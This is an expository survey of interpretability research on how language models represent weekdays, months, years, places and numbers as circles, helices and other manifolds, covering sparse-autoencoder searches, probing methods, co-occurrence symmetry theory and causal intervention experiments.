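An autoencoder can help find planes, even though each of its dictionary vectors is a single direction. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span a plane, but then nearly every point on a circle needs both of them. With more vectors, the autoencoder can spread them around the circle and represent each point using only the vectors near it. In a test on an artificial circle, the sparsity penalty was 1.93 with two dictionary vectors and about 1.27 with ten. A circle should therefore appear in the dictionary as a group of vectors that point in similar directions to their neighbours.

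The search has four steps.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer.
2. Group the dictionary vectors by their cosine similarity.
3. Run the autoencoder on many activations, set the strength of every vector outside one group to zero, and reconstruct each activation from that group alone. Leave out activations on which no vector in the group is active.
4. Plot the reconstructions, or calculate the two indices for them.

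For the projection in step 4, Engels and colleagues used planes defined by pairs of principal components of the reconstructions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them. They calculated the indices in the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, then averaged each index across the four planes. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, the grouping recovered both circles almost exactly.

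### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them by eye. In three clusters, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. For Mistral 7B, they trained autoencoders with 65,536 dictionary vectors on over a billion tokens. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found the weekdays and months again, but no other cluster that was clearly irreducible and easy to interpret. The Mistral circles also included tokens for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

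The indices only partly support the visual impression. In the plane that shows the GPT-2 weekdays best, almost half the points lie in one thin band, far more than for an exact heptagon. Tokens on which the weekday feature is weak may explain this, since they gather near the centre, where one band can include points from several days. Engels and colleagues print no scores for months and years, but they rank all 1,000 clusters by S·(1 − M), using the averages over planes. Weekdays come 9th, years 15th and months 28th. An alternative ranking puts them 8th, 12th and 105th. All three are well above the typical cluster, but several clusters with no obvious meaning score higher, so the indices alone would not have singled out the circles.

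The indices also do not measure the order of the days in those plots. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this order is more interesting than the fact that the days share a subspace. Both indices ignore the labels, so swapping Tuesday and Friday would not change either index. Seven labels can be arranged round a circle in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and only one is the calendar order. For twelve months the number is almost 20 million, so the months are very unlikely to have fallen into order by chance, even allowing for a search through many plots.

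The points in these plots are activations on the day and month tokens, in the middle of each network. At the token "Monday", the model is usually about to predict something other than a weekday. The rank argument about weekdays as outputs therefore doesn't explain this circle, which must have another cause, such as the statistics of the text.

### Is a plane non-linear?

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) titled the first version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah responded to that version in a post for Anthropic, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", where he proposed calling features linear if they add and scale, however many dimensions they have.

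His two conditions allow circular features but limit their shape. Addition works if the feature's plane is nearly perpendicular to those of other features. Scaling works only if each point on the circle lies on a ray from the zero point, so that moving out along the ray makes "Tuesday" stronger and only a change of angle can turn it into "Wednesday". The circles in GPT-2 seem to fit this description. Their first principal component measures intensity, which also determines the circle's radius, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone.

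Much of the earlier evidence for linear features is compatible with this view. A probe for "Tuesday" finds one ray of the cone, and a steering vector for "Tuesday" pushes activations along that ray. Olah thought that most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if addition or scaling failed.

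Engels and colleagues agreed. In the published version they inserted "One-Dimensionally" into the title and explained that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional subspace. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum from the original one:

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each f is now a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and each V is a matrix whose columns span that feature's subspace. Different subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

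Using more dimensions per feature may greatly reduce the number of features a model can represent. Engels and colleagues prove that an activation space of n dimensions has room for at least (1/k)·exp(C·n·δ²/k²) feature subspaces, where k is the largest number of dimensions per feature, δ is the overlap allowed between subspaces and C is a constant. Going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. If the true maximum is close to this lower bound, a model would benefit greatly from using planes only where lines will not do. But their upper bound is far higher, so the actual loss of capacity is unknown.

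In his post, Olah thought it plausible that any multidimensional feature can be rewritten as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so the choice between the two descriptions depends partly on which is more natural. Continuity would favour treating the seven days as a single multidimensional feature, for instance if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues accept that nothing lies between neighbouring days in their main plots, and ran a separate test with times of day to look for intermediate points.

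### Fitting shapes to labelled data

Since the indices ignore the labels, they can't distinguish a circle of weekdays in order from a shuffled one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the labels and compare several candidate shapes. Each shape gives a distance d between any two labels. If y is a date's position in the year, from 0 to 1, then a circle gives

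d = 2·sin(π·min(|y₁ − y₂|, 1 − |y₁ − y₂|)),

a line gives |y₁ − y₂|, and a set of unordered clusters gives 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. The method looks for a linear projection W of the activations that reproduces these distances, by minimising the sum of (‖W(x₁ − x₂)‖² − d²)² over all pairs. It then measures the remaining error on new examples, as a fraction of the total squared distance. The shape with the lowest error, called stress, is the best candidate.

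Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to sentences in which three people do something on different dates. When the question was who did it first, a circle fitted the dates best, although a line from January to December would be enough to answer it. When the question was who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best. The same dates can therefore have different shapes in different contexts, so it is risky to describe a concept's geometry without naming the task.

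However, most of the tests project onto three dimensions, where at most four clusters can be equally far apart. That is enough for four seasons, but it biases the comparison against the cluster hypothesis for hundreds of dates. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions. They also warn that the stress values of rival shapes are often close, and they use repeated cross-validation and significance tests to choose between them.

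The method developed by Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does not require a list of shapes. It fits a manifold, a smooth curve or surface through the activations, in two stages. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year in which a song came out. Modell's probe learns the target as well. In the first stage it looks for a function g of the concept's value z, and a linear function of the activation x, that agree as closely as possible, by minimising

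Σ (g(z) − w·x − b)²

plus penalties for a jagged g and a large w. The function g must have mean zero and variance one, which rules out the trivial answer of a constant. The probe then repeats the search for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. In the second stage, a regression finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function. The fitted manifold is

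u₁g₁(z) + u₂g₂(z) + u₃g₃(z) + …

For an ideal calendar circle, g₁ and g₂ would be a cosine and a sine. Seven weekdays allow at most six uncorrelated functions with mean zero, the same limit as for the log-odds.

Modell tested the probe on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, with 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. The function of release date that the probe predicted best was close to the year itself, but the probe also predicted others. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades, and the probe explained between 34 and 44 per cent of the variance of each on new examples. So although a year is a single number, the curve that represents it bends through several dimensions. For places, many of the functions peaked on individual states. A linear function of latitude and longitude cannot peak on a state, because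 it keeps rising in one direction across the whole map. Location, the textbook example of a separable two-dimensional feature, therefore needs many more than two dimensions in this model.

The probe relies on the concept varying independently of everything else in the text, which is at best approximately true of the titles of real songs and films. For large models, it may also need tens of thousands of labelled examples. It is useful for measuring a concept that a researcher already has in mind, but it can't replace a search for unknown concepts.

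### Can a sparse autoencoder hold a curve together?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines sparse autoencoders, the tool the original search relied on, and distinguishes three outcomes. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of dictionary vectors spans it and works together at every point. It shatters the manifold if each vector covers its own stretch and few are active together. Dilution lies between these extremes, with many partly redundant vectors overlapping.

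They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many dictionary vectors each one needed to reconstruct known manifolds, such as those for weekdays, colours and temperatures. The reconstructions kept improving even when the number of vectors was well above the number of dimensions the manifolds occupy, which indicates dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team, gives the example of temperature, where one dictionary vector is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Someone who inspected either vector alone would see a plausible one-dimensional feature and miss the curve.

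Dilution also creates a problem for step 2 of the search. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant dictionary vectors for each of three manifolds and tried to group them by manifold. Cosine similarity failed, and two measures based on which vectors are active together gave the clearest separation. The first was the probability that one vector is active given that another is. The second came from an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of vectors tends to be active together or separately after accounting for the other vectors.

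The failure is easy to see on a circle, where neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 but days three steps apart point in nearly opposite directions. The procedure for Mistral could still find the weekdays because it linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours, discarding links with a similarity below 0.5, and these links joined all seven days in a chain. The same procedure would break up a manifold that the dictionary covers less evenly, and neither the plots nor the indices would show the whole manifold.

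Engels and colleagues say they may have found so few interpretable examples because their clustering method was weak, because some features have more than two dimensions, or because multidimensional features are rare. Apollo Research suspected a streetlight effect, since circles are easy to see in a flat plot and researchers already knew them from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. The Ising method has since found at least one manifold that nobody was looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping dictionary vectors in this way a workaround, because vectors that respond to several concepts blur the groups. They would prefer tools that treat a whole manifold as the basic unit from the start.

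## Why do weekdays and months form circles?

The statistics of text may explain the circles on the day and month tokens, which the rank argument about outputs does not. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to how often words appear near each other. January occurs near February about as often as November occurs near December, and much more often than near August. If the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, the circle follows by algebra.

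### From word counts to vectors

The derivation is for word embeddings, which are older and simpler than transformers. A word embedding model such as word2vec has no layers. It stores one fixed vector for each word and learns only from pairs of words that occur close together. Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability of finding i and j in the same short stretch of text. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

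PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))].

PMI is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. If two words occur together twice as often as chance, their PMI is log 2, or 0.69.

PMI is closely related to the log-odds at an output layer. If a model must predict a nearby word j from the word i alone, the correct log-probability is PMI(i, j) + log P(j), and the second term does not depend on i. The PMI matrix is therefore the same kind of table as the one used to find the number of dimensions for seven weekdays, except that each context is a single word and the columns cover the whole vocabulary.

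Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that training of this kind approximately finds the main eigenvectors of a matrix M*, with entries

M*(i, j) = 2·[P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)].

This is a close substitute for PMI that stays between −2 and 2. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance, it is 0.67. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only scaled by a constant when multiplied by the matrix. That constant is its eigenvalue. Each dimension of the embedding corresponds to one eigenvector. A word's coordinate in that dimension is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value contribute most to the shape.

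### A cycle of four seasons

A vocabulary of four words is enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose the matrix has these entries:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Summer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Autumn | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Winter | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Each entry depends only on how many seasons apart the two words are, so each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying it by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.2, 0, −1.2, 0), which is the same list times 1.2, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. These two lists are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle in a year. Using them as x and y coordinates puts the four seasons at the corners of a square, in order.

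There are two more eigenvectors. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) shifts all the words by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) has the eigenvalue 0.2. After we scale the eigenvectors to length one and multiply by the square roots of the eigenvalues, the seasons have these coordinates:

- spring (0.77, 0, 0.22)
- summer (0, 0.77, −0.22)
- autumn (−0.77, 0, 0.22)
- winter (0, −0.77, −0.22)

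From above they lie on a circle, and from the side the points are alternately high and low.

The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words. Take a wave, cos(2πkx/L), where x is a word's position in a cycle of L words and k is the number of times the wave rises and falls in one trip round. When we multiply the matrix by this wave, the result at x is a weighted sum of the wave's values at all positions, with weights C(d) that depend only on the distance d from x. Words at equal distances on either side of x have equal weights, and cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2·cos(a)·cos(b). Each such pair therefore contributes a fixed multiple of the wave's value at x. Adding the contributions gives the wave back, multiplied by

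λ = Σ C(d)·cos(2πkd/L),

where the sum runs once over every word in the cycle. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so each frequency gets a plane. For seven days these are the three planes of the simplex, and the plane for k = 1 is the one in calendar order.

### How round is the circle?

How much of the variance the calendar plane contains depends on how quickly the association between words falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the months well. They measure positions from −1 to 1, so a full cycle has length 2, and take

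C(Δ) = exp(−Δ/σ),

summed over repeated trips round the cycle, because a mention of January near April may refer to last January or to the next one. A large σ means that distant months still have some association. For many closely spaced words, the amplitude of the nth frequency is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

The variance is the square of the amplitude. At σ = 1 it is 2/(1 + π²) = 0.184 for the first frequency and 2/(1 + 4π²) = 0.049 for the second, so the calendar circle has about 3.7 times the variance of the next circle. The paper's exact formula for a finite cycle gives a ratio of 3.5 for twelve months and 3.0 for seven weekdays, and it puts 65 per cent of the weekday variance in the calendar plane.

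For closely spaced words, the ratio of the first frequency's variance to the second's is always between 1 and 4. When σ is close to zero, all frequencies have nearly the same variance and the words roughly form a regular simplex, in which no order of the days is special. Even when σ is very large, the second frequency still has a quarter of the first's variance. An exponential association therefore always gives a loop that rises and falls twice on the way round, like the edge of a Pringle crisp, rather than a flat circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and both bend out of the plane.

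### Tests on months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues counted how often the 25,000 most common words appeared within 16 words of each other in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, giving closer pairs more weight. The part of the co-occurrence matrix for the twelve months was close to circulant. The month vectors formed the predicted loop once they calculated the main axes without May, whose counts are distorted because "may" is also a verb.

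In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit on a smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, after separating uses of a word as a month from its uses as a verb. The interval between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the matrix entries. Along the first four principal components, the month vectors had an average cosine of 0.96 with the predicted positions, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, where a perfect cycle would give 30 and 60.

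The exponential curve fails on the diagonal of the matrix, which records how often a month occurs near another mention of itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that changing every diagonal entry by the same amount doesn't change the eigenvectors or their order. However, it does change the ratio of their variances. For the four seasons, adding 1 to each diagonal entry raises the eigenvalues from 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.2 and 1.2. The theory therefore predicts the order of the months more reliably than how flat the circle is. Karkada and colleagues say they usually don't predict the absolute size of the amplitudes correctly, though the relative sizes appear right.

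The researchers also gave Gemma 2 2B, a language model, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and took the activation at the last token. The activations for the months also formed a circle. Historical years, which have no cycle, formed an open curve in both the embeddings and Gemma. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components varied slowly across the map, although in Gemma the researchers had to discard the first component, which mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

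The years also show why a linear probe can succeed on a curved feature. A straight line from 1900 to 2020 can be written as a sum of sine waves, so a probe can recover the year by adding up the waves in the embedding. Karkada and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components the probe uses, and the error on these year embeddings followed that trend. So an accurate linear probe for the year is not evidence that years lie along a single direction.

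These tests cover months but not weekdays. The same argument should apply to weekdays if the association between two days depends mainly on the interval between them. The symmetry may be less exact, though, because people write about Saturday and Sunday differently from the other five days.

### Removing the months from each other's statistics

If the circle came only from how often months occur near other months, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting P(i, j) to P(i)·P(j) for every pair of months, as if they occurred independently, which makes all 144 month–month entries of M* zero. The abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they deleted no sentences. Their method is cleaner because it leaves the counts between months and all other words unchanged.

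The months (again without May) still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between the month vectors also came close to the original entries, even though those entries were not used to compute the embeddings.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year tᵢ:

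P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g has its peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, their PMI depends only on the difference between their favourite times. The matrix for all the seasonal words is then circulant, and the months are just twelve of its rows.

All of these words contribute to the yearly wave's large eigenvalue, which doubles if the number of seasonal words doubles. The months contribute only 12 × 12 entries, each between −2 and 2, so setting them to zero can't change any eigenvalue by more than 24. With enough seasonal words, this change is too small to disturb the main eigenvectors. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could still reproduce the altered matrix exactly, but one with 1,000 dimensions keeps the broad seasonal pattern and loses the zeros that would make the months look unrelated.

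Karkada and colleagues also tried much smaller vocabularies. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle without any month–month entries, but the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. They chose the seasonal words by a score that uses the known order of the months, so the experiment shows that a few such words are enough, but it is not a blind test. A comparison with randomly chosen words avoids this problem, and there the error also fell as they added words, but more slowly.

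### When the same statistics give a direction

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, had already applied this kind of analysis to concepts with two values. In their model, each word has a list of binary attributes, such as male or female and royal or not royal, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, an attribute multiplies P(i, j) by 1 + s if the two words share its value and by 1 − s if they don't.

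The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term for each attribute, and each term has a single eigenvector that matters. For gender, this eigenvector has one value for male words and the opposite value for female words, so changing a word from male to female always adds the same vector. In this model, the difference between "king" and "queen" is exactly the difference between "man" and "woman", however strong the attributes are.

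With gender and royalty both at s = 0.5, the PMI of a word with itself is 0.81. It is −0.29 for "king" and "queen", which differ in one attribute, and −1.39 for "king" and "woman", which differ in both. In the order king, queen, woman, man, the PMI matrix is circulant too, and the four words form a square like the seasons. But the alternating pattern that moved the seasons up and down has an eigenvalue of zero here, so the square is flat and its opposite sides are exactly parallel.

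Without the logarithm, the entries would be 2.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The alternating pattern would then have an eigenvalue of 1, compared with 2 for each attribute, and the differences would no longer be parallel in an embedding that included that pattern. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings built from the logarithm solved more analogies than those built from the raw ratios, and did not lose accuracy with more dimensions.

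In a longer cycle, such as the days of the week, the step from each item to the next can't always be the same vector. Seven equal steps would lead from Monday back to Monday, so each step would have to be zero. Gender avoids this problem because the step from "queen" back to "king" is the reverse of the step from "king" to "queen". So the same log-ratios produce a direction for an independent binary attribute and a circle for a cyclic concept.

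The assumption behind the parallel differences is very similar to Jiang and colleagues' assumption of constant odds. Both require the ratio between the male and female word to be the same for every pair. Korchinski and colleagues report that their result still holds after adding noise to the counts, removing most of the vocabulary, or removing the word pairs that make up an analogy.

Real words have both kinds of property, and Karkada and colleagues combined them in a model where each word has a time of year and a list of binary attributes. If the time of year and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the PMI is the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, which occupy perpendicular subspaces. Engels and colleagues proposed this arrangement for language models, though here it depends on an independence assumption that can only be approximately true.

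### Circles from lack of room

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain the month circle through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained an autoencoder on lists that record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The network compresses each list to m numbers and then reconstructs it, so each word has a direction in a space of m dimensions. When the network reconstructs one word, the other words in the passage interfere because their directions are not perpendicular to that word's direction.

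Interference can help a network when words are correlated, although it is usually seen as noise to filter out. If "December" is in the passage, "Christmas" probably is too, so it helps if their directions overlap. At m = 1,000, the month directions formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words near the months they occur with.

In this account, whether features form a circle depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle; with six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs; and with twelve, it gave each feature its own axis. In the network trained on Wikipedia, the month directions also became nearly perpendicular as m grew, while Roman numerals remained in order.

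Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the circle. The squared weights add up to d if each of d features has a separate vector of length one, but only to m if the model projects all the features onto the m main components. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second solution incurs a tenth of the penalty.

In the word-embedding theory, circles can form without a shortage of dimensions. An autoencoder has to tell the words apart, and with enough dimensions it does this best by ignoring their correlations. A word embedding's dot products, however, have to match the co-occurrence statistics, so the embedding has to reproduce their cyclic pattern however many dimensions it has. A language model's task seems closer to a word embedding's, because a model of any size should give "snow" a higher probability after "December". Training models of different widths on the same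 text would show whether the circles fade as the width grows.

Co-occurrence isn't the only possible cause of a circle. Networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) also arrange numbers in circles, although no two numbers in Prieto and colleagues' training data were correlated. The network needs the sine and cosine of each number to do the sum. When Prieto and colleagues replaced all the other dimensions, more than 90 per cent of the total, with their averages, accuracy was still 94 per cent. When they removed only the sine and cosine dimensions, it fell to 3 per cent. A weekday circle in a language model could come from the statistics of text, from calculations with dates, or from both.

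### What distance round the loop measures

A loop that bends through extra dimensions can still preserve distances along its length, and Modell and colleagues give a condition for this. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own unit vector and that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of d².

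The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a very small step of size d in the feature, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)·d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. A long path is a series of small steps, so the length of any path along the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times its length in the feature. On an ideal circle, the cosine is about 1 − d²/2 for a small angle d, so g′(0) = −1/2 and the constant is 1.

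Modell and colleagues tested this by estimating distances along the manifold through chains of neighbouring points. For the dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the years were almost perfectly in order, but the distances were not proportional to the time between them, because recent years were further apart. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 was released in 2019. They chose this scale after seeing the first result, so it needs to be tested on another model.

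If the stretching is real, it limits the symmetry argument, because statistics that depend only on the interval between two years can't explain why recent years would be further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues' result also doesn't explain where the distance comes from. For dates, one possible source is co-occurrence, since words with similar seasonal associations get similar vectors.

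### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extend the derivation from cycles to any group, which is a set of rearrangements that can be combined and undone. For example, the shifts that move every month forward by the same number of places form a group. If the rearrangements in a group leave M* unchanged, standard mathematics gives the possible shapes of the embedding, and the text determines only the size of each component.

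They tried this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The symmetry group consists of transpositions, which move every chord up by the same interval, and inversions, which exchange major and minor. This symmetry accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how often chords occur near each other. In the main plane of their embeddings, the chords formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The average cosine between the chords' actual and predicted positions was 0.98.

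Storan and colleagues tested the theory in large language models using 188 stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found arranged on a sphere in several models. If associations depend only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere together with finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of a circle's higher frequencies. These patterns appeared in the expected order in five of seven models. In layer 72 of Mistral Large 2, the objects had an average cosine of 0.92 with their true positions, against 0.12 for shuffled ones. But averages for each range of angles explained only about half of the variation in the dot products between activations, so much of the structure has some other source.

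A set of astronomy books produced a weaker sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. Storan and colleagues kept the four of 24 books in which objects close together in the sky also tended to appear close together in the text. This selection makes the result less surprising, though they argue that a corpus of only 131,000 words could not have produced a much sharper sphere.

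### Deep layers and circles learned from a prompt

The theorems apply to models with one fixed vector for each word. Storan and colleagues say that extending them to a language model's activations depends on an empirical premise. The extension is plausible because a circle in the initial token vectors can persist in the residual stream, but later layers can also change its shape.

The word "May" can be a month or a verb. A fixed vector for it has to average over both meanings, but a language model can use context to separate them. When Karkada and colleagues gave a model only the name of a month, May stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper place through successive layers.

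Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed that a prompt can create a new circle. (This is not the Park who wrote the work on polytopes.) They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" round an imaginary ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long series of neighbouring pairs. As the prompt grew longer, the words' average activations came to follow the order of the ring. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as on the ring.

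The model's training text cannot have contained this ring, so the statistics of that text don't explain it directly. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model estimates co-occurrence within the prompt and then does something like the same factorisation. If so, the theory would extend to deep layers, but this is still a hypothesis.

Park, Lee and colleagues then arranged the seven weekdays around a ring in a scrambled order. In layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. This result should be compared with the same components before the prompt, because the calendar circle's second frequency already places days three steps apart next to each other. A new ring that linked exactly those days would appear in the third and fourth components even if the model had learned nothing from the prompt, a problem that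 the rings of unrelated words don't have.

With enough examples, the model nevertheless followed the scrambled order in its predictions, although the calendar circle still had the most variance.

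## Does the model calculate with the circle?

A circle that arises from the statistics of text may play no part in what the model does with dates. Questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" can test this, because a circle would make them easy. Friday is four steps round from Monday, so three more steps complete the turn and lead back to Monday. A model that worked this way would not need a separate step to handle the end of the week.

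### Addition by rotation

The small networks that arrange numbers in circles for modular addition do work roughly this way, which made the idea plausible for language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe earlier studies in which researchers took one-layer transformers apart to see how they use these circles. Adding two numbers a and b means adding their angles, which requires multiplication:

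cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

The logit of each candidate answer c is then proportional to cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct answer. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. Some small networks have similar circles but use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, so finding a circle in the activations is not enough to tell which algorithm a network uses.

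### Swapping the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues looked for this kind of calculation in language models. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with a similar version for months. Seven starting days and seven intervals gave 49 weekday questions, and twelve starting months and twelve intervals gave 144 month questions. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models did very poorly when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. GPT-2 also has weekday and month circles, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the calculation.

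The experiment changed the activation at the token for the starting day. For one layer at a time, it went as follows:

1. Reduce the activations at that token to their five main principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that sends day k to the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).
3. Choose a different starting day and put its ideal point in place of the original one. Set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts.
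4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logit of the original answer with that of the new one.

If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the intervention replaces Monday's point on the circle with Wednesday's, the answer should change from Wednesday to Friday. The new point comes only from the label, so the intervention cannot bring in other information from a prompt about Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues made 294 such swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, swapping the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle because the five-component swap left the other dimensions unchanged, and these could still indicate the old day. The circle swap set those dimensions to their average values.

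At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the original answer ended up on average 2.58 below the logit of the new answer, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. The plane from the sparse autoencoder search did nearly as well, with a difference of 2.01. It also transferred better between layers. When used at layer 6, the plane from layer 8 still gave a difference of 2.32, but the fitted probe from layer 8 had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the circle is just a pattern the probe found in 49 prompts.

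Another test moved Mistral's layer 5 activation to points throughout the plane, from the centre to twice the normal radius. The model's answer depended on the angle, which is evidence that the angle encodes the starting day.

These swaps show that two coordinates on the day token are enough for later layers to identify the day, but not that those layers rotate anything. A model that identified the day from the angle and then looked up the answer in a table would respond to the swaps in the same way. Mistral's mistakes also fit poorly with rotation. It got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong, although seven days is a full turn of the circle and should lead back to the starting day.

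Engels and colleagues found some evidence about the calculation itself. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt and used regression to remove everything they could predict from the starting day and the interval separately. At layer 25 of Mistral, what remained formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that later layers might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but they did not test this.

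### Numbers on a helix

Language models also add ordinary numbers, and how they represent these numbers matters for dates. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found strong repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in GPT-J's activations for successive numbers. The first principal component also rose roughly linearly from 0 to 99.

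They combined these patterns in one formula. The activation for a number a is approximately a matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this is a helix, a circle that moves along a line as it turns. With four periods, it is a line combined with several circles, which they call a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 are at the same point on it. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, while the line and the circle with period 100 separate 14 from 24.

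To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the helix formula's value for a different number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to the sum with the new number. At the best layer, the rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's real activation. Nine principal components of the real activation gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

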